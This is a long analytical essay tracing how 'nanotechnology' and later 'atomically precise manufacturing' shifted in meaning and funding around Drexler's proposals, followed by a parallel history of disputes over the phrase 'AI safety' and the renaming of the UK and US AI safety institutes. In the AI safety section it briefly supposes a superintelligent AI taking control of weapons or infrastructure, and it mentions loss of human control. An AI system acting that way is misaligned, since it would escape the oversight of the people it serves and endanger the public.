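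However, McCray shows that Congress heard many other arguments. Supporters warned of competition from Japan and Europe and promised that the program would attract students into science. Smalley told the House that nanotechnology was "intrinsically small science" and would support individual researchers, not just a few giant laboratories. Senator Trent Lott liked the idea that new facilities might go to states such as Mississippi. One participant told McCray that vocal support from industry, especially semiconductor companies, had been a "critical factor". Members who read the 2000 plan could also see that its goals were materials, electronics and sensors. They may have been excited by Drexler's promise and still known that they were paying for something else.

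The years before 2000 also count against the claim of diversion, because molecular manufacturing had no established funding for the broad definition to divert. Drexler testified at a Senate hearing eight years before the NNI, and the enthusiastic chairman of that hearing became vice president the following January. Yet the federal efforts that McCray describes from the 1990s include a nanoparticle program, a shared facility at Cornell and research on measurement, but no program for assemblers.

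Two sets of records could change this conclusion. Drafts of the 2003 bill between May and November, along with letters to McCain's staff, would show who rewrote the study clause and why. Rejected grant applications would matter more, because Drexler would have a strong case if they showed that reviewers had praised an assembler proposal and an official had then refused it for fear of bad publicity.

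### Could a narrower program have won any money?

Defenders of the NNI can answer that Drexler's supporters lost no funding to the broad definition, because Congress would not have provided billions of dollars without a broad coalition. If this is right, we would expect narrower requests to have done badly in Congress, and the NNI's success to have depended on how many people stood to benefit.

McCray compares the NNI with the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas that the government abandoned partway through construction. Opponents had complained that the collider would serve a small elite of physicists and a single state. The NNI spread its money across disciplines and regions, and it still met resistance. Senator Christopher Bond, who chaired the panel that controlled the National Science Foundation's budget, told the foundation's officials to "count me skeptical"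 about multi-agency programs. A half-billion-dollar request for molecular manufacturing alone, backed by a few research groups and no industry, would almost certainly have failed.

Molecular manufacturing therefore had no claim on the NNI's billions, but that doesn't explain why it got almost nothing. Just 0.1% of the $20.9 billion the government spent through 2015 would have been about $21 million, or $1.4 million a year. A program of that size didn't need a large coalition. Roco's nanoparticle program at the National Science Foundation cost about twice as much, and it began years before he had organized a coalition. A single willing agency could have funded a similar program for molecular machinery, and the NNI's definition would have allowed it.

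Internal papers from the White House budget office would help test whether a coalition was needed. They might show whether anyone considered a smaller or more focused program in 1999 and what happened to the idea.

### Experiments that a reviewer could fund

The remaining explanation is that Drexler's proposal had no near-term plan for reviewers to approve. Grant panels usually want to know what the applicant will do in the next three years and how anyone will tell whether it worked. If the lack of such a plan was the obstacle, we would expect even sympathetic reviewers to have hesitated, and related research with testable steps to have won funding under almost any name.

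The National Research Council's review fits this closely. Its committee took the proposal seriously, went beyond its instructions to consider it, and still found no research plan. Related research did well. Omar Yaghi shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals whose makers choose the metal ions and the molecules that link them. The National Science Foundation, the Energy Department and the Defense Department all helped pay for his work. Chemists design the crystals' molecular structure, but they can make and test the crystals without first building a molecular machine.

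Many researchers worked on the first step that Drexler proposed in 1981, designing new proteins, but they pursued it as biochemistry and for their own reasons. Drexler lacked a convincing series of experiments leading from designed proteins, or from a probe that moves single atoms, to a factory. Jones thought that the probe experiments had proved harder and less useful than expected, which would have made reviewers more cautious.

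This explanation is somewhat circular, because working out a series of experiments takes time and money. The committee placed Drexler's analysis outside the mainstream of both science, which seeks new knowledge, and engineering, which usually designs things that people can build soon. Agencies organize their review panels around those two activities, so no panel was an obvious fit for a proposal of this kind. Its reviewers might also have read that molecular manufacturing belonged to a "lunatic fringe". A dedicated program could have chosen panels with an interest in the goal and paid for the planning first. But it would still have faced the same lack of experiments, and a narrower definition of "nanotechnology" would not have changed that.

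The lack of experiments explains the absence of grants before 2006 at least as well as hostility does, and it requires fewer assumptions about motives. It is a weaker excuse after 2006, because the committee had described the kind of work that would help, and an agency that wanted to know whether Drexler was right could have invited proposals for very little money.

The agencies' files should show whether any of them considered funding molecular manufacturing, how many researchers applied, and what the reviewers thought. A small number of applications would be hard to interpret. Some chemists may have seen no promising experiment, while others may have had one in mind but decided that the subject would ruin their chances of a grant. Only interviews could tell these reasons apart, because the agencies would have no records of people who never applied.

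## From "nanotechnology" to "atomically precise manufacturing"

Drexler had used four names for his proposal and suggested a fifth by the time the National Research Council reviewed it in 2006. He and his colleagues had added two more by the end of 2007, including "atomically precise manufacturing" (APM), the name he made central to his 2013 book. The proposal also changed over those years, but mostly at different times from the name.

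### The earlier names

Drexler's first phrase was "molecular engineering", and McCray traces his use of it to the late 1970s. It suited a paper about designing proteins as machine parts, but it was a weak name for something new, because chemists could say they had been engineering molecules all along. Few of Drexler's readers had seen the word "nanotechnology" when he took it up in the mid-1980s, so it didn't have that problem.

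"Molecular" came back by 1991, in "molecular nanotechnology" and "molecular manufacturing". The Foresight Institute had objected to the broader British meaning of "nanotechnology" in 1990, so the longer names were probably meant partly to exclude that meaning. The two names aren't quite interchangeable. In 2015 Drexler discussed his terms with Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organization that was looking into the subject. Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), describe "molecular nanotechnology" as "a broad and less well defined concept" and "molecular manufacturing" as roughly the same as APM.

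In 2003 Drexler suggested "zettatechnology", which never caught on. "Productive nanosystems" did a little better. A productive nanosystem assembles small molecular building blocks into atomically precise products under programmed control. Ribosomes do this, so a biologist could agree that productive nanosystems exist without believing in assemblers.

Drexler explained the latest name in a 2013 University of Groningen interview, *The solution to all our problems*. He said "nanotechnology" was "too broad and flexible", and that people now used it for so many things that it distracted from the main idea. He had made a similar complaint in 2004. Peterson's 1998 prediction that her side would have to keep adopting new names has been right so far.

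### The 2007 roadmap

*Productive Nanosystems* (2007), a technology roadmap, gave APM its first formal definition. Such roadmaps set out the research needed to reach a technical goal. The Foresight Nanotech Institute produced this one with Battelle, a nonprofit that manages several US national laboratories. The steering committee included Drexler; Paul Alivisatos, who had belonged to Roco's original planning group; and Fraser Stoddart, a chemist who later shared a Nobel Prize for molecular machines. Richard Jones took part in the workshops, and three national laboratories hosted working groups.

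*Nanotechnology roadmap published* (Drexler 2007) described the project as the first broad effort to work out how existing laboratory techniques could lead, step by step, to more advanced products. That was close to what the National Research Council had found missing. The roadmap sets some specific tasks, such as making reproducible microscope tips and positioning them to within a tenth of a nanometer, but its later stages are much vaguer. The contributors conceded that without concrete designs they could say little about how long those stages would take or what they would cost.

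The roadmap defined APM as any manufacturing technology that can make atomically precise structures, components and devices "under programmable control". The manufacturing equipment does not have to be small, and nanoscale machinery has a separate definition, under "atomically precise productive nanosystems". By the roadmap's definition of APM, two forms already existed in 2007. In tip-based APM, a scanning probe patterns a surface. In bio-based APM, the molecular machinery of living cells makes proteins and DNA.

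A scanning probe could make one pattern of about a hundred atoms at a time. Structural DNA design could make a hundred billion copies of a framework of about a million atoms in a single laboratory run, but only out of DNA. The contributors expected the two lines of work to converge. They projected machines that build solid engineering materials within 10 to 25 years, and arrays of such machines making products as complex as ordinary manufactured goods within 15 to 30. Both periods are now under way, and no one has built either system.

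This broad definition let scientists who worked with microscopes and scientists who worked with DNA regard themselves as already doing APM, without having to endorse a desktop factory. In 2004 Drexler had complained about a coalition that formed around a broad definition, and he had now helped to assemble a smaller coalition in much the same way. The important difference is that this definition still required atomic precision, which excluded products such as nanoparticle sunscreen.

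The contributors hadn't given up the old word either. They called atomic precision "the guiding vision for nanotechnology", which was a claim about the purpose of the whole field. Peterson (2008) used both the old name and the new one in the headline *Nanotechnology Roadmap for Atomically Precise Manufacturing Now Available*. The roadmap's title used "productive nanosystems", a term the editors had already marked as obsolete in their list of abbreviations.

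### Two conditions

Drexler's book *Radical Abundance* (2013) made APM the center of his case to the general public. McCray quotes its two-part definition of APM, "manufacturing using machinery based on nanoscale devices" and "products built with atomic precision".

A process can easily meet one condition without the other. A chemist who makes a pure drug in a flask gets atomically precise molecules without using nanoscale machinery. A scanning probe can place single atoms exactly, but the instrument that moves it is large. In a tree, molecular machinery builds the wood, but no two pieces have the same arrangement of atoms.

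Some existing production arguably meets both conditions. Drug companies make insulin in engineered microbes, whose ribosomes are nanoscale machines and whose product is atomically precise. Drexler clearly had something more ambitious in mind than insulin production. Under the fuller definition he gave Open Philanthropy in 2015, APM would use arrays of nanoscale devices to guide reactive molecules, turning simple, cheap chemicals into an extraordinarily wide range of high-performance products.

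### Factories in place of assemblers

The largest engineering change, from free-moving assemblers to fixed factories, had happened by 1992, long before the new name. Drexler returned to the subject in a 2004 paper, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", written with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology.

Phoenix and Drexler's abstract, in Foresight Institute's *drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*, starts from Feynman's observation that people could build and operate nanometer-scale machines. Molecular construction is precise, so identical copies should be easy to make. Production systems could then increase their own capacity quickly and cheaply, which suggested that self-copying machines might run out of control. Phoenix and Drexler rejected only this last step, because a production system can make the parts for another without being able to move around, run on natural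 materials or copy itself unaided. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, added that systems that don't replicate themselves are also simpler and more efficient.

Phoenix had published his own factory design in 2003, in which very large numbers of small units work in parallel. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle trace it to earlier designs by Drexler and Merkle, so the 2004 paper defended an existing approach.

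Drexler told Open Philanthropy that in such a factory, parts spaced one nanometer apart and moving at ten centimeters a second would let one device perform about 100 million reactions a second. If each reaction added one carbon atom, the factory would need about 50 trillion devices to make a kilogram of product in 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. Nobody could assemble that many by hand, so earlier machines would have to make them. Drexler thought one factory could build another, probably as separate pieces that fit together.

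Growth could still be very fast. *Nanosystems* estimates that production systems could double their own stock in less than 10,000 seconds. At that rate, given enough materials and energy, one factory would become about a million in under two and a half days. The 2004 paper addresses runaway accidents and does not rule out this kind of growth. Open Philanthropy therefore worried less about gray goo than about people using such factories to produce new weapons quickly and cheaply.

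In 2015 Drexler also outlined a more modest starting point, a kind of 3D printer made of biological molecules and working in liquid. Tiny motors, controlled by light, would move its head in steps of about a nanometer. The head would remove a protective chemical group from a chosen spot, and a building block drifting in the liquid would attach there, so the head wouldn't need to pick anything up. People could use such printers to make better ones, gradually reducing the role of the liquid, until they had dry factories that worked with hard materials. Jones doubted that soft machines could lead to hard ones in this way.

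Much of this makes Smalley's "magic fingers" objection less relevant, at least to the early stages. Drexler also stressed that APM doesn't include a "universal assembler" that could make any possible object. He had used that phrase as a section heading in *Engines of Creation*, though he wrote there that assemblers would have limits. McCray sees more continuity than change, and writes that APM "harkens back" to the earlier program of building things atom by atom. He is right about the goal, but the machines and the route to them are different. Drexler could still have described both as "molecular manufacturing".

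### McCray's idea of a rehabilitation

McCray had another explanation for the new name. In November 2013 he compared Drexler to once-prominent Communist Party members who fell out of favor and later returned to public life. Drexler had been at Oxford since 2011, and was writing for *The Guardian* and speaking at TEDx events. McCray saw the new book as the main event of this comeback and as a "pivot away from nanotechnology". He thought the new name was a good strategy, because it was more precise and because "manufacturing" suggests industry and jobs, but he doubted that such reinventions usually change much.

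This fits Drexler's public activity better than it fits the name. McCray had only skimmed the book when he wrote, and APM had been in the roadmap for six years by then. Drexler had also been suggesting replacements for "nanotechnology" since at least 2003, so he didn't invent this one for his return. The book's subtitle, *How a Revolution in Nanotechnology Will Change Civilization*, still uses the old word, which is odd if he wanted to leave it behind. Perhaps he or his publisher wanted a word that bookshop customers would recognize.

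The book was still tied to the old dispute despite the new name. The University of Groningen interviewer found an "underlying bitterness" in it about the ridicule Drexler had faced. The article also notes that Drexler couldn't give a single example of the manufacturing he described. Drexler replied that this was like asking someone in the 1950s for the largest available sample of moon rock, when the useful question was how big a rocket they would need to fetch one.

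That is a fair reply to a demand for finished products. But engineers in the 1950s were already launching rockets, and they could use what they learned from each launch in the next. Drexler needed comparable tests for his early machines, which he couldn't get by changing the name.

### Who took up the name

The name "APM" worked fairly well for discussing molecular manufacturing without confusing it with coatings, but much less well for attracting money and researchers.

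In *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* (2013), a report connected with Oxford's Martin School, Drexler and Pamlin accepted the NNI's size-based meaning of "nanotechnology" and kept "atomically precise manufacturing" (APM) for production based on artificial productive nanosystems. They added another label, "high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing", for systems capable enough to transform many industries, explaining in a note that they wanted "a clearly distinguishing label". Within six years of the roadmap, Drexler was putting a qualifier in front of APM, as he had once put "molecular" in front of "nanotechnology".

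Open Philanthropy's 2015 review is the best example of the name "APM" helping a discussion. Its staff wanted to know which future technologies might cause a global catastrophe. They had seen arguments that APM and molecular nanotechnology might, but no such arguments about other nanotechnology, so they set the rest aside. Because the review uses the name "APM", readers are unlikely to think it is about products such as sunscreen.

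The new name does not appear to have created a field. Open Philanthropy reported that universities gave APM little explicit attention and that nobody was running a focused research effort. The Foresight Institute, the largest listed organization with available figures, had revenue of $814,135 in 2013. The NNI's budget was more than $1.5 billion. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field.

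The Department of Energy came closest to providing a program. In August 2015 its Advanced Manufacturing Office held a workshop on APM in Berkeley. Forrest (2015) opened the meeting with *Integrated Nanosystems for Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, which gave the roadmap's definition and credited Drexler with a "compelling vision" for high-throughput production. Lloyd Whitman (2015), the White House's assistant director for nanotechnology, gave one of the keynotes. This was a considerable change from the NNI workshop of December 2003, which no futurists attended.

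Forrest argued to the department that materials without defects would save energy because they would be much stronger, so vehicles and other products could be much lighter. He suggested that the United States was using 50 quads (quadrillion British thermal units) a year more than it needed to, which was about half of all the energy the country used. The first item on his list of things to do was a detailed analysis to verify that number.

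In December 2016 the office invited applications for research money and listed APM as a subtopic. Zyvex Labs, a Texas company that develops scanning-probe methods, wrote that no American agency had explicitly offered money for APM before. The company was applying for the money and had every reason to celebrate the label, but the claim is specific and plausible. Department of Energy's *Emerging Research Exploration* (2018) lists the 24 projects that won awards, worth up to $35 million together. Four of the descriptions mention atomically precise manufacturing:

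| Recipient | Award | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Zyvex Labs | $2,457,452 | Removing single hydrogen atoms from a surface with a scanning probe and putting other atoms in their place |
| University of Texas at Dallas | $2,417,938 | Making "molecular assembler microscope tips" work 100 to 1,000 times faster |
| Dana-Farber Cancer Institute | $1,215,204 | Building billions of molecular printers |
| University of California, Los Angeles | $1,000,000 | Making atomically sharp tools that grab and position molecules |

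The four awards add up to about $7.1 million. That is roughly five years of the small program, costing 0.1% of NNI spending, that a single willing agency could have afforded before 2015. More than two-thirds went to the two projects that used microscope tips. Only the Dana-Farber project clearly proposed to make things with nanoscale machines, as Drexler's definition requires. (His old word "assembler" had survived in the Dallas project, attached to a microscope.)

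It is hard to say how much of this money was due to the name. According to the Foresight Institute, Forrest was a longtime member who had known Drexler and Peterson since his student days at MIT. He had also contributed to the roadmap. An official without these ties might never have asked for an APM subtopic under any name. But the name and the roadmap probably made Forrest's job easier, because he could show his managers a published definition that national laboratories had helped to prepare.

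The Department of Energy kept using similar language in later rounds of small-business awards. It gave a company called Tiptek about $200,000 for the "atomically precise manufacturing" of qubits, the basic elements of quantum computers. It also gave larger awards, of about $1.1 million each, to microelectronics projects at Zyvex and other firms under the heading "Atomic Precision". These are useful, testable projects that a reviewer can approve, and none of their titles mentions a molecular factory.

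### Is the new name loosening too?

The word "nanotechnology" started to spread when people could apply it to work they were already doing. If the same thing is happening to "atomically precise manufacturing", we would expect people to use the term for existing techniques that don't meet Drexler's conditions. DNA origami and fabrication with a scanning probe are two good test cases.

| Definition | DNA origami | Scanning-probe fabrication | What decides the answer |
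|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap, 2007 | Yes, as bio-based APM | Yes | Control has to be programmable, but the equipment can be any size. |
| *Radical Abundance*, 2013 | Doubtful | No | The machinery has to be nanoscale. Enzymes can make the DNA, but the strands fold by themselves. |
| Drexler and Pamlin, 2013 | No | No | The work has to use artificial productive nanosystems. |
| Open Philanthropy, 2015 | No | No | The method has to make large objects. |
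| Energy Department, 2016 | Only if flawless | Only if flawless | Every atom has to be in its specified place. |

Drexler and Open Philanthropy both exclude scanning probes from APM, Drexler because of the size of the machinery and Open Philanthropy because of the size of the product. They therefore differ on the molecular printer that Drexler described in 2015. He called the later, dry factories a "more mature form" of APM, which implies that the printer would be an early form. Open Philanthropy's rule would exclude the printer because its products would be microscopic. A huge bank of scanning probes that somehow built a visible object would count under Open Philanthropy's rule but not under Drexler's. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that APM "lacks a precise definition".

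The broadest definition in the table came first, and Drexler helped to write it, so the dates don't fit a steady drift in meaning. He narrowed the term six years later, and he and Pamlin pointed out in a note that the roadmap had also included scanning probes. But the Energy Department had the money, and Forrest used the roadmap's version. One of his slides presents APM as a combination of two known techniques. The first removes chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon, which Lyding's group had done in the 1990s. The second uses a gas to deposit one silicon atom wherever a hydrogen atom is missing. Repeating the two steps builds up a solid shape. The machine that does this is a large microscope, though the method may well be a good way to make small devices.

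The 2016 call for applications was broader still. According to InterNano, the call covered building blocks including engineered proteins, DNA and metal-organic frameworks. Chemists had been making metal-organic frameworks for years without calling the work APM.

Definitions of atomic precision also differed on defects. The call, as quoted by Zyvex Labs, allows "no defects, missing atoms, extra atoms, or incorrect (impurity) atoms". The roadmap's contributors would include a complex structure of 10,000 atoms with a few defects but not a flawless water molecule, which they considered too simple. Read literally, the call would exclude the complex structure and might admit the water. Participants in an energy workshop run by the Foresight Institute (2015) required only that "most" atoms be in specified places.

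Forrest did resist one attempt to broaden the name. His list of objections he had heard included the claim that atomic layer deposition, which manufacturers use to coat a surface one thin layer at a time, already was atomically precise manufacturing. The method controls the thickness of a layer very well, but it doesn't choose where each atom goes. Yet one of the Department of Energy's later "Atomic Precision" awards was for atomic layer deposition of electronic switches.

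Similar phrases are spreading faster than APM. ATLANT 3D, a company that deposits extremely thin layers of material at chosen spots, has used "atomic-scale manufacturing" and "atomic-layer additive manufacturing", according to *ATLANT 3D Scales Atomic-Level Additive Manufacturing for Chips and AI*. Drexler (2015) had already used a similar label, "Molecular Additive Manufacturing", in *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks*, his keynote at the Berkeley workshop. "Additive manufacturing" is the industrial term for 3D printing, which the office hosting the workshop already supported.

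The meaning of APM has loosened a little, mainly to include scanning probes and precise chemistry, but much less than that of "nanotechnology" did. This is partly because it is harder to call a skin cream "atomically precise" than to call it "nano". The lack of money is probably a bigger reason. Companies and scientists adopted "nanotechnology" when governments were offering billions of dollars for it, and governments have never offered comparable funding for APM.

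Recent laboratory work can also attract attention under headlines that use neither "nanotechnology" nor "atomically precise manufacturing". In September 2026, AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reported that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules "with atomic precision". Two months earlier, Posch (2026), in *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*, covered research on building carbon structures by mechanical control. "Mechanosynthesis" means bringing reactive molecules together by controlled motion, the central operation in Drexler's proposal.

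## The dispute over "AI safety"

Drexler chose new names for his subject because "nanotechnology" had come to mean too many other things. Some researchers who fear that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity have a similar complaint about "AI safety". They used the phrase for work to prevent this, and others now use it for work on car crashes and racial bias as well. Safety engineers can answer that "safety" had a settled meaning in their profession before anyone applied the word to AI. Other scholars think "AI safety" should cover every kind of harm from AI, regardless of who used the phrase first.

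### A phrase chosen for its breadth

*"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* is an essay on the history of the phrase "AI safety" by a founding research director of the British government's AI Safety Institute. The author belongs to the community that worries about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe, and writes that this community adopted the phrase around 2015 to make its work look more legitimate. The phrase put preventing human extinction in the same field as keeping self-driving cars from crashing.

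The essay's example is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and five colleagues. They wanted to prevent unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design. That description covers both a car that misreads a road sign and a superintelligent machine that pursues a badly specified goal.

If this history is right, people who work on existential risk broadened the phrase themselves, and outsiders did not take it from them. The essay is one person's recollection, but others in the community argued openly for similar tactics. One proposal was to talk about "AI accidents", which range from racist software to the destruction of humanity, so that skeptics could agree about small accidents before they considered large ones. Opponents warned that this would muddle the issue, and that computer science departments would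 relabel ordinary research once money became available.

The broad phrase attracted people with other interests. Yarin Gal, the institute's other research director, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher. According to the essay, people had popularized the longer term to fight the dilution that had seemed useful a few years earlier.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) is a research agenda built on the longer term "existential safety". It says its authors knew of no technical agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. So about five years after the community adopted "AI safety", its technical plans still tended not to name the danger that worried it most. ARCHES also admits to neglecting many "non-existential safety" issues, a phrase that concedes those issues are part of safety too.

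Some people with the same fear dislike "safety" because it suggests the wrong goal. Anyone can make an AI system safe by making it useless, and they want a powerful system that leads to a good future. They may also use "safe" for a much weaker standard than aviation authorities would accept for an aircraft. Under one definition used among them, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human breadth of ability, is safe if deploying it carries no more than a 50 percent chance of killing over a billion people. They reason that most of the difficulty lies in getting from near-certain disaster to even odds, and that anyone who managed this with a useful system could then reduce the danger much further.

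### Safety as engineers use it

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from the engineers' meaning of "safety" and argue that the term has undergone concept creep. This is the psychologist Nick Haslam's name for the gradual widening of concepts connected with harm. A concept creeps horizontally when people apply it to new kinds of case, and vertically when they apply it to milder ones. "Bullying" once meant repeated, intentional aggression by children against weaker children. It crept horizontally when people began to use it for behavior in offices and online, and vertically when they used it for single or unintended acts.

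Fearnley and Habli take their definition of safety from safety science, the discipline behind international standards for car electronics and other equipment that can injure people. By this definition, a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and the acceptable level depends on the industry and the use. Fearnley and Habli compare this definition with recent statements by AI researchers, governments and research institutes, but they don't count how often people used "AI safety" in each sense from year to year.

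They find horizontal creep toward injustice, such as hiring software that rejects people because of their race or gender, and toward existential risk, such as a superintelligent AI that takes control of weapons or infrastructure. Their examples of vertical creep concern health. Safety engineers have traditionally dealt with death, broken bones, burns and severe trauma, while some AI researchers now want safety tests to check whether a chatbot leaves its users anxious or depressed. On this reading, the people who work on extinction and the people who work on bias have both stretched the word "safety" beyond its engineering meaning.

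The case for putting a subject outside safety is much stronger for bias than for extinction. The engineers' definition already covers a machine that killed everyone, because it would harm human health. Fearnley and Habli point out that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value. Those are new kinds of harm, but they matter separately only if people survive. The clearest difference between extinction and an air crash is the evidence. Engineers can estimate the chance of a crash from tests and past failures, but nobody has such records for superintelligent machines. This is a good reason to distrust estimates of the risk of extinction, but it doesn't put the subject outside safety.

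Fearnley and Habli attribute the creep mainly to advances in AI, which can now cause kinds of harm that older machines couldn't. This explains the concern about how chatbots affect mood well, but the existential meaning less well, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014, years before the chatbots they discuss.

A larger problem is that they start from another field's meaning of "safety" rather than an earlier meaning of "AI safety". They acknowledge in a footnote that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety in particular. They show convincingly that the two fields use the word differently, but they would need dated examples of the phrase "AI safety" to show that its meaning changed.

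They don't judge whether the creep is good or bad on balance. One benefit they see is that developers may have to be more explicit, for example by stating which harms are covered by a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The costs include quarrels over the field's purpose. After Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit in 2023, John Tasioulas of Oxford complained that governments had stretched "safety" to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the American agency responsible for preventing injuries at work also had to prevent discrimination and help people who had lost their jobs.

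### Every kind of harm

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues in detail for the broad meaning that Tasioulas and Albergotti dislike. It proposes that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if the project aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This definition covers bias, privacy and economic harm as well as bioterrorism and rogue machines. It leaves out subjects such as legitimacy (whether a company has any right to make decisions about people) and justice (what it owes to those it has wronged).

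Many researchers already endorse something like this definition, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini complain that these researchers don't follow it, often treating work on bias or misinformation as marginal to the field. Even the Wikipedia article on AI safety, which defines the field by harmful consequences in general, adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue, among other things, that small and large harms can have the same cause. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because it learned from text that contained both. Most technical work also consists of experiments on existing models. If AI safety covered only future catastrophes, two teams could run similar experiments, and only the team that linked its results to future systems would be doing AI safety.

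Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that the broad definition would prevent more harm. They imagine a research community that ranks projects purely by how much harm each would prevent, and compare it with one that considers only future catastrophes. The first community could still put work on catastrophes at the top of its list if that work would prevent the most harm, though they suspect it wouldn't.

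This argument is nearly true by definition, because the imagined community ranks its projects correctly, but real funders make mistakes. Biased software has identifiable victims, and a grant committee can check within a few years whether a project helped them. The committee can't check work on extinction risk in this way, so it could easily neglect that work even if it was worth more. A separate field guards against that mistake, although its members may make the opposite one and overrate the danger they have built their careers on. Which mistake is more likely depends on the people and institutions involved.

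The broad meaning had political support before this paper. Fearnley and Habli report that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, called for an "expansive" definition at the 2023 summit that would include damage to democratic institutions and poor working conditions in the AI supply chain.

### Who appears to have changed the word

Early usage doesn't clearly support any of these groups' claims to the term. Harding and Kirk-Giannini believe the catastrophic meaning is as old as the phrase "AI safety", but their evidence is one undated statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization that influenced the field's early development. They also cite writers who connected AI safety with safety engineering. One pair did so in 2013, two years before the date the essay gives for the phrase's adoption.

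"AI safety" has no agreed original meaning, so who looks like the newcomer depends largely on the starting point. The table applies four possible starting points to the same cases.

| Starting point | Human extinction | Biased hiring software | Chatbot that helps a terrorist | Who appears to have changed the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | Arguable | New | Usually a matter of security | People who work on bias, and perhaps people who work on extinction |
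| Early work on existential risk | Original | New | Original only if the attack could threaten humanity | People who added everyday harms, some of whom feared extinction themselves |
| "Concrete Problems", 2016 | Covered, as an accident | Covered, if nobody intended the bias | New | People who added deliberate misuse |
| Any harm from AI | Covered | Covered | Covered | Anyone who narrows the phrase |

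Deliberate misuse causes less argument than bias or extinction, but it is the biggest addition to the 2016 definition. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) includes a similar description of AI safety, as the prevention of "unintentional harm to life or critical systems". A terrorist who uses a chatbot to plan an attack intends the harm, so "security" is arguably the better word for stopping him. The British government has since chosen that word.

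### The British and American institutes drop "safety"

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute on November 2, 2023, as the summit ended. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, officials promised to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave four areas for early tests:

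- abilities that could help criminals or people seeking weapons
- effects on society, including biased output and discrimination
- weaknesses in a system's safeguards
- abilities that could lead to a loss of human control

Harding and Kirk-Giannini later defended a similar definition. The summit itself focused more narrowly on misuse and loss of control, though the UK government wrote in its introduction to the event that it did not mean to minimize wider risks to society.

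On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the organization the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would study risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, he told the UK Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better reflected the priorities the institute's team had always had. Kyle (2025) also wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other programs in his department were addressing bias.

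Kyle's claim of continuity doesn't match the 2023 plan, which included biased output and discrimination in one of the four areas. But he may still be right about what the staff mostly did. Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the institute since its launch, agreed that it had focused on security from the start, and the summit's priorities also suggest this. Spending figures for each of the four areas would show how much work on bias the institute had been doing.

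The institute dropped the word "safety" but kept working on loss of control, which matters a great deal to people who fear extinction. In both the letter and the statement, Kyle cited a warning in the 2025 International AI Safety Report that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The first grants under the new name, worth up to £200,000 each, were partly for research on the "oversight and control" of highly capable systems, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The AI Security Institute's website now describes its mission broadly, as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI".

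The change worried people who favored the broad meaning. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticizes AI companies, interpreted the UK institute's new partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a turn toward military and national security uses of AI.

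The American government went further in June 2025, when it turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Department of Commerce announced the change in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) and told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also asked the center to look for hidden vulnerabilities in rival countries' AI systems and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

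The American announcement mentions neither bias nor loss of control. Its list of risks is only a set of examples, but officials could cite the word "demonstrable" as a reason to leave out dangers that nobody has yet observed. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, was more hopeful and described the new center as continuing the institute's core mission.

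Politics probably explains part of the retreat from "safety". *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* argues that the Trump administration and technology companies linked the word with "wokeness", and used that link to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. Lutnick did complain of "censorship and regulations" when he announced the American change, and the British government specified that its institute would not work on freedom of speech. If so, the word's broad meaning hurt people who work on existential risk, because opponents of work on bias could attack the name that both groups shared. But neither government gave this as its reason for dropping the word.

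### The existential meaning today

The existential meaning is still widely used. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote a 2024 study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues that describes members of the AI safety community as generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". Some critics think this meaning has become too dominant. Fearnley and Habli quote Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's complaint in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) that attention to existential risk has perhaps overshadowed decades of engineering work on reliable systems.

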